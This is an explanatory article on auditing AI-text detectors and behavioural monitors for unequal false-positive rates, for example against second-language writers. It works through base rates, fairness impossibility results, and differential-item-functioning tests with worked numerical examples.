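# Auditing AI-text detectors and behavioural monitors for unequal error rates across groups

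## What detectors and monitors decide, and how they can be wrong

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely a piece of writing is to have come from a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A behavioural monitor is an automated system that scores people's conduct or messages for suspected wrongdoing or danger, such as cheating in an exam or defrauding a welfare office. Universities, publishers, online platforms and governments use these tools to decide whom to question, block or investigate. Both sometimes flag innocent people, and they may do so more often in one group than in another. This concern became prominent for detectors when Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) reported, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, that seven detectors misjudged most of a set of English-test essays by Chinese learners but very few essays by American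 schoolchildren. Auditors measure such differences and try to find their causes.

### From a score to a flag

Nearly all of these systems compute a score and flag a case as suspect if the score passes a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. A looser threshold catches more AI-written text but also flags more text that people wrote themselves.

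Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, show how much the choice of threshold can affect results. They rescaled the outputs of 13 detectors to a 0-to-1 scale, flagged everything above 0.5, and ran the detectors on documents that non-native English writers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT existed. The share flagged ranged from 0.0% to 100.0% across detectors. A detector that flags everything is useless at that threshold, but the figure partly reflects where 0.5 fell on its scale. To avoid this problem, Emi and Spero (2024), the founders of a detection company, in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, first set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human-written texts, and then compared how much AI text each one caught.

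Some products return a verbal label, so the auditor must decide which labels count as flags. Emi and Spero report that a competitor, GPTZero, wrongly flagged 7.7% of one set of learners' essays, or 1.1% if the label "possible AI content" counted as a pass.

A detector score of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that a machine wrote the text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) warns that people often read the score as the detector's degree of certainty, which can mislead. The chance that a flagged text is AI-written also depends on the share of AI-written texts among all those checked, as Bayes' rule shows.

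Four outcomes are possible, and every error rate comes from counting them. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector, and that students wrote 900 of them and a language model wrote 100 (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written (innocent) | 27 false positives | 873 true negatives | 900 |
| AI-written (guilty) | 81 true positives | 19 false negatives | 100 |
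| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the tool flags, here 27 of 900 human texts, or 3%. The false negative rate is the share of guilty cases that it misses, here 19 of 100 AI texts, or 19%. Many papers report the complements of these rates. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of guilty cases that the tool flags (81%), and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it passes (97%). The base rate is the share of all cases that are guilty, here 10%.

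All of those except the base rate come from reading along a row. Reading down the first column gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are guilty, which is 81 of 108, or 75%. So a quarter of the accused students are innocent, even though the false positive rate is only 3%. The figures differ because the false positive rate is a share of all innocent students, while the quarter is a share of those flagged.

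Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is 95.4% here. It is a poor guide to how well the detector works, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same texts.

### How detectors score a text

Park and colleagues sort detectors into token-statistics methods, zero-shot methods and trained classifiers. (Watermarking, in which a model's developer plants a hidden signal in its output, is a separate approach that needs the developer's cooperation.)

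Token-statistics methods measure how predictable a text is. A language model goes through the text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and gives each token a probability in light of what came before. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N ).

If a sentence has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This means the sentence was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words. If the last word were a rarer one with probability 1/128, the perplexity would double to 8. Language models tend to produce probable words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign that a model wrote the text.

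Perplexity does help distinguish machine text from human text. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured the logarithm of perplexity for Czech texts written by humans and for counterparts written by GPT-4o. The human texts averaged 3.30 and the machine texts 2.14, or perplexities of roughly 27 and 8.5 if the logarithms are natural. But the kind of text affects perplexity about as much as who wrote it. Human-written thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 averaged 2.34, much closer to the machine average than to the 3.30 for human texts.

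The prompt also affects how probable a text looks, but the detector doesn't have access to it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain word combinations that look very improbable without the request. This gives the answer high perplexity, so a simple perplexity detector classifies it as human-written.

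Zero-shot methods, which are not trained on labelled examples of human and machine text, try to correct for this by comparing probabilities with one another. The Binoculars method of Hans and colleagues uses two closely related language models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a measure of how improbable the second model's predictions are under the first on the same text. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays about the same. Human text averages around 1, and the method flags anything below 0.901, including the capybara passage, which scored 0.73.

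*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares a passage with up to 100 slightly rewritten versions. It makes each version by blanking out two-word stretches of the passage until about 15% of the words are gone, then having another model fill the gaps. If a model wrote the passage, nearly every rewrite should be less probable under that model than the original, whereas rewrites of a human passage may be more or less probable. The method flags the passage if the average drop in probability is large.

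Zero-shot methods typically still need labelled texts for calibration, as *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese texts, points out. A threshold that suits the writers in the calibration sample may not suit others.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of applying a fixed formula. Its developers collect texts whose origin they know, label them "human" or "AI", and adjust a neural network or a simpler statistical model until its output separates the two. What the classifier measures therefore depends on the texts it was trained on. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) describes such classifiers as performing exceptionally well when the texts under test closely resemble the training texts. In practice, the texts being checked can easily differ from the training texts.

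### Why plain writing can look machine-made

L2 writers, who are writing in a language they learned after their first, often have fewer words to choose from. Where a native writer might pick any of a dozen verbs, an L2 writer picks the common one, which has a higher probability. Conventional phrasing is also predictable. After "on the other", the word "hand" is almost certain, so it adds almost nothing to perplexity.

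Tang and van Hell (2024), in *Learning to Write Rationally*, used the language model GPT-2 to measure how predictable the words were in 11,000 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign applicants, and 400 essays by native speakers. The TOEFL writers' words were more predictable. The gap with native speakers was more than twice as large for the TOEFL writers with the lowest grades as for those with the highest, as we would expect if limited vocabulary were the cause.

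L2 writers' vocabulary tends to lower perplexity, but their mistakes raise it, because a misspelt word or a wrong ending is improbable. Al Ali and colleagues found that vocabulary has the larger effect in English. On their log scale, the TOEFL essays from the 2023 study averaged 2.5 and the American pupils' essays 2.99. In Czech, whose word endings give learners many more chances to make mistakes, essays by non-native writers averaged 3.48 and those by native schoolchildren 3.19. So a perplexity detector need not disadvantage L2 writers in every language. Even in English, the two groups' scores overlap a good deal, since scores within each group vary by about 0.4 either side of the average.

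A text can also be predictable because the language model has effectively memorised it. Hans and colleagues found that the US Constitution scored 0.76 on Binoculars, well inside the range the detector classifies as machine-written.

Classifiers can acquire a similar weakness from their training data. If most of the human texts are by fluent native writers, and the AI texts are plain and repetitive, the classifier will treat plainness as a sign of AI, whoever the writer is. Al Ali and colleagues ran into the general problem twice. A simple word-frequency classifier, trained on Czech journalism, fiction and non-fiction, wrongly flagged 1.0% of human texts of the same kinds but 80.2% of the thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. Their neural classifier seemed to favour native writers, passing 71.6% of the native children's essays and 52.4% of the L2 essays. However, the children's essays contained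 non-breaking spaces, which none of the other collections had. Replacing these with ordinary spaces lowered the native children's pass rate to 42.4%, below that of the L2 writers.

Further training can remove errors that a detector learned in training. Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human documents, including 165,000 by people writing English as a second language. For each document in the training set, a language model wrote a "mirror" on the same topic and of similar length, so that the network could not use subject to tell human text from AI text. They then ran the network on the rest of the pool, added the human texts it wrongly flagged and new mirrors to the training set, and trained again. On held-out second-language texts, the false positive rate fell from 1.44% to 0.01%. Because this was a company's test of its own product, on texts from the same pool as the training material,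 it is stronger evidence that the weakness can be fixed than that it has been fixed for all texts.

Low perplexity does not fully explain unequal errors. When Al Ali and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the English essays from the 2023 study, its scores barely correlated with perplexity, but it still flagged more of the TOEFL essays.

### Monitors of conduct, and the trouble with knowing the truth

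Behavioural monitors vary more than detectors do. Exam-proctoring software scores webcam video, sound and screen activity for signs of cheating. Abuse filters score posts and comments for signs of abuse, and a platform may hide the message or suspend the account. In schools, safety systems scan what pupils type on school accounts and alert staff to possible violence or self-harm. Welfare-fraud models rank benefit claimants by how suspicious their claims appear, so that an agency can decide whom to investigate. Companies that sell access to AI models check users' requests for misuse, such as seeking help with malware, and may refuse the request or close the account.

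The error table applies to all of them, with "innocent" and "guilty" as the row labels. Filling it in is another matter.

Auditors can treat essays from well before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as human-written, so any flag on them is a false positive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested this assumption on 20,100 web pages from an early control period. An openly available detector flagged 1,593 of them, about 8%. Pangram 4, a much stricter commercial detector, flagged 2, neither of which was among the 1,593. If those 1,593 pages had contained machine text, Pangram 4 should have flagged many of them.

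Newer texts are not guaranteed to be human-written. In the Czech study, Plagramme flagged 4% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 and 11% of those from 2023 to 2025. The 4% is an error rate, but the 11% also includes an unknown share of correct flags, where students did use a chatbot.

Old texts are also an imperfect test of a detector. Language models may have memorised them, which inflates the errors of perplexity methods, or a classifier's developers may have trained on them, which makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. These problems are still easier to manage than those of auditing conduct.

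The auditor of a proctoring system or a fraud model cannot use a date to identify people who must be innocent, and so has to rely on somebody's later verdict, such as a misconduct panel's finding or an investigator's report. Usually such verdicts exist only for people the monitor flagged, so they fill only the left-hand column of the table. The auditor can then calculate the positive predictive value but not the false positive rate, unless guilt is so rare that counting every unflagged person as innocent introduces little error. The verdicts may also be wrong, and more often for one group than another, particularly if the people giving them could see the flag.

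### Three complaints that people confuse

Auditors call the group that they fear a tool disadvantages the focal group, and the group they compare it with the reference group. "The tool is biased against the focal group" can mean any of the following:

- The tool flags the focal group more often, counting innocent and guilty together.
- It flags innocent members of the focal group more often, so their false positive rate is higher.
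- Its flags on the focal group are less often right, so the positive predictive value is lower.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the matching fairness standards their usual names. Statistical parity means equal flag rates across groups. Error rate balance means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Predictive parity means equal positive predictive values.

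One complaint can be true while the others are false. Suppose the 1,000 essays in the table come from the reference group, and the focal group also has 1,000 essays, 300 of them written by a language model. If the detector's error rates stay the same, it flags 21 of the focal group's 700 human-written essays and 243 of its 300 AI-written ones. That is 26.4% of the focal group's essays, compared with 10.8% of the reference group's. But a human-written essay has the same 3% chance of being flagged in either group, and flags are correct more often for the focal group, 92% of the time against 75%.

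The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that these findings can both be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ this way, a score with predictive parity cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both groups.

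For an innocent person, the false positive rate matters most. A gap in flag rates between groups is little evidence about their false positive rates unless all the texts predate chatbots. In that case none of them is AI-written, so the share flagged is the false positive rate. But such texts cannot be used to work out how often a flag in a real classroom is right, because that depends on how many of the students used AI.

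## How base rates turn small error rates into wrong accusations

How often a flag is right depends on the base rate p, the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F. Out of N essays, pN are AI-written, and the detector flags T × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are human-written, and it flags F × (1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags makes N cancel and gives Bayes' rule:

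positive predictive value = pT / ( pT + (1 − p)F ).

The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of something divided by the chance of its opposite. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives

odds that a flag is right = p/(1 − p) × T/F.

The first factor, the prior odds, depends only on how common AI use is, and the second, the likelihood ratio, depends only on the detector.

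Suppose a university checks 9,000 essays by native speakers and 1,000 by L2 writers. The detector catches 90% of AI-written essays in both groups, but it wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays by native speakers and 5% of those by L2 writers. The table gives the expected counts if 10% of the essays in each group are AI-written, and if 1% are. All the figures are invented.

| Group and AI use | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
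|---|---|---|---|
| Native, 10% | 810 | 81 | 90.9% |
| L2, 10% | 90 | 45 | 66.7% |
| Native, 1% | 81 | 89.1 | 47.6% |
| L2, 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15.4% |

The likelihood ratio is 90 for native speakers and 18 for L2 writers. At 10% AI use, the prior odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1 for a flagged native speaker and 2 to 1 for a flagged L2 writer. L2 writers wrote a tenth of the essays but account for 45 of the 126 wrong flags, or 36%. A university that looked only at the combined total would see that 88% of its flags were right, but not that flags were less reliable for L2 writers.

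When AI use falls to 1% in both groups, the detector's error rates stay the same, but five out of six flags on L2 writers are now wrong. The detector flags 5.9% of all L2 essays and 1.9% of all essays by native speakers, so anyone who used flags to measure cheating would conclude that L2 writers cheat three times as often, even though both groups cheat at the same rate.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through a similar case, in which a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 of them correctly and 495 human-written essays wrongly, so 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right.

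Scores shown as percentages have the same problem. Schnell points out that a score calibrated on a collection that is half AI-written may be badly wrong in a classroom. Suppose that 98 of every 100 texts scoring "98%" in such a collection really are AI-written. The prior odds were even, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-written, the odds that an essay with that score is AI-written are 49 to 99, a probability of 33%.

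### Searching for rare offenders

The problem is worst when almost nobody is guilty. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector screening for US government employees, includes a calculation for 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller 90% of the time. The reviewers considered this better than real polygraphs could achieve.

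With the threshold set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,606 people fail the test, and 1,598 of them are loyal. With a stricter threshold, 41 people fail, but only 2 are spies, and the other 8 spies pass. That threshold still classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly.

When few people are guilty, even a much more accurate test flags many innocent people for each guilty person it catches. The National Research Council calculated this ratio for a workforce with one spy per 1,000 employees and a threshold that catches 80% of spies. A test with an accuracy index of 0.60 would flag 741 innocent employees for each spy caught, and a test with an index of 0.90 would flag 208. If half the people tested were guilty, the more accurate test would flag 0.21 innocent people for each guilty person caught.

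This is why a polygraph can be useful in a criminal investigation and nearly useless for screening. The National Research Council considered a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 that catches half of all liars. If investigators already think a suspect is 50% likely to be guilty, a failed test raises that probability to 81%. If 1 in 1,000 employees being screened is guilty, an employee who fails has a 0.4% chance of being guilty.

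The reviewers advised agencies to use a failed screening test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. They noted that doctors can use imperfect screening tests because they often have a more accurate test to check the result, whereas the polygraph has no such follow-up. For a suspicious essay, Schnell suggests looking at drafts or holding an oral examination. But he notes that performance in an oral examination depends on verbal fluency, so the examination could itself disadvantage L2 writers.

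The polygraph may also have unequal error rates across groups. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the physical reactions that examiners expect from liars. Because spies are so rare, the share of each group that fails the test would be almost the same as its false positive rate, so an auditor could compare the groups' false positive rates without knowing who the spies were.

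Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. Its example is a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. If the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

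Catching more intrusions only slightly increases the share of alarms that are right. At the lower false alarm rate, that share is 58% for software that catches 70% of intrusions and 67% for software that catches all of them. In the odds formula, raising the true positive rate from 70% to its maximum of 100% improves the odds that an alarm is right by a factor of 1.4, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate improves them tenfold.

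When Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests, several systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to his target. He expected the person on duty to start ignoring alarms once about half of them were false. Research on operators in power stations and factories suggested that this might happen at an even lower proportion of false alarms.

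### When one group offends more than another

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and catches 90% of AI-written ones in both groups, but 10% of essays are AI-written in one group and 2% in the other. Flags are right 90.9% of the time in the first group and 64.7% in the second. The fivefold difference in false positive rates in the earlier example caused about the same drop. So if misconduct panels clear a larger share of flagged students in one group, an auditor can't tell from that alone whether the detector wrongly flags honest writers in that group more often or fewer of its members cheat.

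Groups do differ in AI use. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants. At the same setting, GPTZero flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT, so false positives could explain very little of the 31-point difference.

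With AI use this common, wrong flags are a small share of all flags. If the 0.8% rate still held for both groups in 2025, at most 0.8 of every 100 applicants were wrongly flagged. At least 97.9% of the flags on domestic applicants and 98.8% of those on international applicants would then have been right. An applicant who didn't use AI would still have faced a 0.8% risk of being wrongly flagged.

### What the impossibility results rule out

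Chouldechova's result about unequal base rates follows from the odds formula. Write PPV for the positive predictive value, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. The true positive rate is 1 − FNR, so the formula becomes

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − FNR)/FPR.

Solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The proof does not depend on how the tool works. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates must differ by the same ratio as the prior odds. If the detector catches 90% of AI texts and 90.9% of its flags are right in both of the earlier groups, with 10% and 2% AI use, the false positive rate must be 1% in the first group and 0.18% in the second. Honest members of the group that uses more AI would be more than five times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

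In the COMPAS data, the base rates of 51% and 39% give odds that differ by a factor of 1.6. If the predictive values and false negative rates had been equal across groups, the false positive rate would therefore have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

The one exception is a tool that never flags an innocent person. All its flags are right in both groups, and it can also miss the same share of guilty people in each, whatever the base rates. A very low false positive rate comes close to this. If the detector flagged 1 in 10,000 human essays, its flags would be right 99.9% of the time in a group with 10% AI use and 99.5% of the time in a group with 2%.

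Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% are guilty.
- Balance for the negative class: innocent people have the same average score in both groups.
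- Balance for the positive class: guilty people have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. To see why, take a group of N people of whom a share p are guilty. Calibration makes the sum of everyone's scores equal the number of guilty people, pN. If innocent people average x and guilty people average y, then

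(1 − p)x + py = p, and so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The two balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means every guilty person scores 1 and every innocent person scores 0. If p is the same, giving everybody a score of p satisfies all three conditions, but that score can't distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

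Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the groups have nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as well as software, because the proof uses only the scores and the outcomes.

Both results allow a detector to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates in groups with different base rates, as in the example where both rates are 1%. But a larger share of its flags will then be wrong in the group with the lower base rate. An operator might try to equalise the error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group.

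A detector could also have equal false positive rates and equal predictive values across groups, but only by missing more guilty people in one group. In the example with 10% and 2% AI use, catching 17% of the first group's AI texts instead of 90% would make flags on that group as unreliable as flags on the second.

The impossibility results also don't justify unequal error rates when base rates are equal. In the first example, both groups used AI at the same rate, so the detector did not have to wrongly flag 5% of L2 writers' essays and 1% of native speakers'. A company that blamed such a gap on these results would have to show that L2 writers use AI more and that its flags are about equally reliable for both groups.

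### Which rate matters to whom

According to Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, researchers do not agree on which fairness criterion to use and must choose one to suit the setting. People disagree partly because they know different things.

An honest student's risk of being wrongly flagged is the false positive rate for writers like her, however many of her classmates cheat. A dean who receives a flag doesn't know whether the student is honest and needs to know what share of such flags are correct. This share, called the positive predictive value, depends on how many students cheat.

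The dean can treat flags on the two groups alike because they are equally reliable, but honest students in one group are still five times as likely to be flagged as honest students in the other. Equal false positive rates wouldn't ensure that flags were equally reliable in both groups.

Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that institutions set a "policy cap", a maximum acceptable false positive rate. Under the procedure in Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use*, the institution chooses the cap, sets the detector's threshold to meet it, and then checks whether the detector still catches enough AI text. The cap limits an honest writer's risk of being flagged, but the share of accusations that are wrong still depends on how many essays are AI-written. With a cap of 0.5%, which Jabarian and Imas call stringent, and a detector that catches 90% of AI text,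 5% of flags are wrong if 10% of essays are AI-written, and 35% are wrong if 1% of essays are.

A detector can also meet a cap on its overall false-positive rate while wrongly flagging one group much more often than another. At a university where native speakers write 90% of the human-written essays and L2 writers write 10%, a detector could wrongly flag 0.1% of the native speakers' essays and 4.1% of the L2 writers' and still meet a cap of 0.5%. An institution that wants to protect both groups has to check the rate for each.

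### Screening the same person again and again

A student may submit dozens of essays during a degree. If the detector wrongly flags a share F of human-written essays, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that an honest writer is flagged at least once in n essays is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ.

Over 40 essays, an honest writer has a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag if the false positive rate is 1%, and an 87% chance if it is 5%. Even at the 0.5% cap, the chance is 18%. The chance of two or more wrong flags is 6% at the 1% rate and 60% at the 5% rate, so a university that treats one flag as bad luck and two as a pattern would widen the relative gap between the groups.

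A detector's errors on one person's essays may not be independent, because the essays tend to share a style. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that false accusations depend on how far student writing overlaps with AI output. If that overlap varies between students, their error rates can differ widely even when the average is 1%.

Suppose one honest writer in ten has a 10% chance of a wrong flag on each essay and the other nine have none. The average rate is still 1%. Over 40 essays, about 10% of honest writers receive at least one wrong flag, compared with 33% if every writer had the same 1% rate. But nearly all the writers at risk are wrongly flagged at least once, and they receive four wrong flags on average. In general, when wrong flags are concentrated on some writers and the average rate stays the same, fewer honest people are ever flagged, but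 those people are flagged more often.

A second flag is also weaker evidence when false flags cluster on the same students. In a class where 10% of students use AI for every essay, suppose the detector catches 90% of those essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If its errors are independent, one flag gives odds of 10 to 1 that the student used AI, and flags on two essays give 900 to 1. If the detector instead flags one honest student in a hundred every time and never flags the others, the odds are still 10 to 1 after one flag but only 9 to 1 after two. The second flag adds no evidence of guilt, because an honest student who received the first was certain to receive the second.

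Each applicant in the admissions data submitted five essays, which allows a rough check of whether the detector's errors were independent. When Isley and colleagues counted every essay that GPTZero labelled "AI" or "mixed", at any level of confidence, the detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of essays from 2020 and at least one essay from 6.4% of applicants. The applicant figure would have been about 6.8% if errors were independent, and 1.4% if the detector had flagged all five essays from the same few applicants. So the errors were close to independent, at least across the essays in one application. A group's average error rate could still conceal a few writers whom a detector flags repeatedly, and an auditor needs several texts from each person to find them.

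A second detector's flag adds evidence only if that detector doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The results for ordinary web pages are encouraging. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that two detectors both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

The results were very different for the 91 TOEFL essays in the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. Schnell recounts that the seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of them, and that all seven flagged the same 18. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most. Many of the detectors relied directly or indirectly on how predictable the words were, so an L2 writer who tried a second detector could easily have been wrongly flagged again.

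## Differential item functioning: testing a detector as if it were an exam question

If a detector wrongly flags L2 writers more often than native speakers, it may be reacting to something specific to second-language writing, or it may flag weak writing by anyone and the L2 writers in the sample may have written more of the weak essays. Exam designers face the same ambiguity. If immigrant pupils solve a maths problem less often than native-born pupils, its wording may be needlessly difficult, or the immigrant pupils may have had less maths teaching.

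Testing specialists have methods for separating these explanations. Suk and Han date the concept of test fairness to the 1960s and describe the analysis of differential item functioning, or DIF, as an essential part of developing American exams such as the SAT and the GRE. An item is a single exam question. It shows DIF if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. With Y = 1 for a correct answer, θ for ability and G for the group, an item has DIF when

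Pr(Y = 1 | θ, G = focal) ≠ Pr(Y = 1 | θ, G = reference).

*DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from "impact", the overall difference between the groups' results. A difference in ability can produce impact without any DIF.

Checking exam questions for DIF is routine. For example, *An Exploration of Differential Item Functioning with the easyCBM Middle School Mathematics* (Anderson, Park and colleagues, 2016) checked maths questions for DIF between English-language learners and other pupils, and by sex, ethnicity and special education. A question with DIF is not necessarily unfair, so experts review it to decide whether the difference comes from something the exam is supposed to measure (An and Kim, 2025, *Beg to DIFfer*).

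To test a detector this way, an auditor treats each essay as an exam candidate and "flagged" as its response. If people wrote all the essays, the chance of being flagged is the false positive rate. A matching variable, such as the essay's topic or quality, takes the place of ability. The raw gap is the difference between the groups' false positive rates before matching, and the matched gap is the difference that remains afterwards. *Test Fairness in the New Generation of Large‐Scale Assessment* includes a precedent from automated essay scoring, a chapter by Zhang, Dorans, Li and Rupp on "differential feature functioning".

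### Two detectors and three bands of essays

In this invented example, an auditor runs two detectors on 2,000 human-written essays, 1,000 by L2 writers and 1,000 by native speakers. Markers have already sorted the essays into three quality bands.

| Quality | L2 essays | Native essays | Detector A flags, both groups | Detector B flags, L2 | Detector B flags, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 600 | 100 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
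| Middle | 300 | 300 | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Strong | 100 | 600 | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Detector A flags 60 + 12 + 1 = 73 of the L2 essays, or 7.3%, and 10 + 12 + 6 = 28 of the native essays, or 2.8%. Within every band it flags both groups at the same rate, so the raw gap of 4.5 percentage points arises entirely because more of the L2 essays are weak.

Detector B flags 11.0% of the L2 essays and the same 2.8% of the native ones, a raw gap of 8.2 points. To find the matched gap, the auditor takes the difference between the groups in each band and weights it by the number of L2 essays there:

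(600 × 5 + 300 × 2 + 100 × 1) / 1,000 = 3.7 points.

This calculation is called standardisation, and Dorans and Holland report that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the TOEFL, uses it to describe DIF. It splits Detector B's raw gap into 4.5 points from the two groups' different mix of essays, as with Detector A, and 3.7 points from differences between L2 and native essays of the same band. Per 1,000 essays, L2 writers receive 37 more wrong flags than they would at the native speakers' rates.

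### The Mantel-Haenszel test

A matched gap can arise by chance. To check, ETS uses a test that Mantel and Haenszel published in 1959 for research on disease. The auditor makes a small table for each quality band:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | a | b |
| Native | c | d |

In a band with n essays, the odds of a flag are a/b for L2 writers and c/d for native speakers, so the odds ratio is ad/bc. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands, giving more weight to those that carry more information:

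α = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n).

For Detector B's weak band, a is 90, b is 510, c is 10 and d is 90. That adds 8,100/700 = 11.57 to the top of the fraction and 5,100/700 = 7.29 to the bottom. The middle band adds 8.64 and 5.64, and the strong band adds 1.70 and 0.84. The result is 21.91/13.77, or 1.59, so an L2 essay has 59% higher odds of a wrong flag than a native essay of the same quality. For Detector A, the odds ratio is exactly 1. If the auditor ignored quality and put all the essays into one table, the odds ratios would be 4.29 for Detector B and 2.73 for Detector A.

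The significance test compares the number of flags on L2 essays with the number we would expect if flags fell at random within each band. L2 writers wrote 600 of the 700 weak essays, so of the 100 flags in that band we would expect them to receive 85.7. They received 90. Over all three bands they received 110 flags, against an expected 101.9. The test statistic is

χ² = ( |Σa − ΣE| − 0.5 )² / ΣV,

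where E is the expected number for a band and V = (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) / (n²(n − 1)) is its variance. For Detector B the variances add up to 18.6, so χ² is 3.14. If there were no DIF, chance alone would push the statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so 3.14 falls short of the usual standard of significance. Many analysts leave out the 0.5, including An and Kim, who note that it distorts the rate of false alarms. Without it the statistic is 3.56, which is still too low.

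With ten times as many essays and the same flag rates, χ² rises to about 35, far above the cut-off, but the odds ratio is still 1.59. In the small audit, the ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 2.59, so the data are consistent with both a fair detector and one that more than doubles L2 writers' odds of being flagged. In the large audit, the interval narrows to 1.36–1.86.

### Do the exam cut-offs suit rare flags?

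Since a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference significant, ETS also considers its size. It multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 2.35, which puts the difference on a scale called delta. Detector B's odds ratio has a logarithm of 0.465, or 1.09 delta. *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* sets out the three ETS classes, which in delta units are roughly as follows:

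- Class C, moderate to large: a difference of at least 1.5 delta (an odds ratio of about 1.9) that is also significantly greater than 1 delta.
- Class B, slight to moderate: at least 1 delta (an odds ratio of about 1.5), and significantly different from zero.
- Class A, negligible: everything else.

Detector B falls into class A with 1,000 essays per group, because its result is not significant, but into class B with 10,000 per group. An auditor who used the labels as they stand would call the difference negligible in the smaller audit only because of its sample size.

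Another problem with the cut-offs is that the same difference in delta can mean very different gaps in percentage points. If half the native speakers answer an exam question correctly, a difference of 1 delta in the other group's favour means that about 60% of that group do, a gap of ten percentage points. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of native speakers' essays, a difference of 1 delta means that it wrongly flags about 1.5% of L2 essays. That gap is only half a percentage point, but the detector wrongly flags L2 essays about 50% more often.

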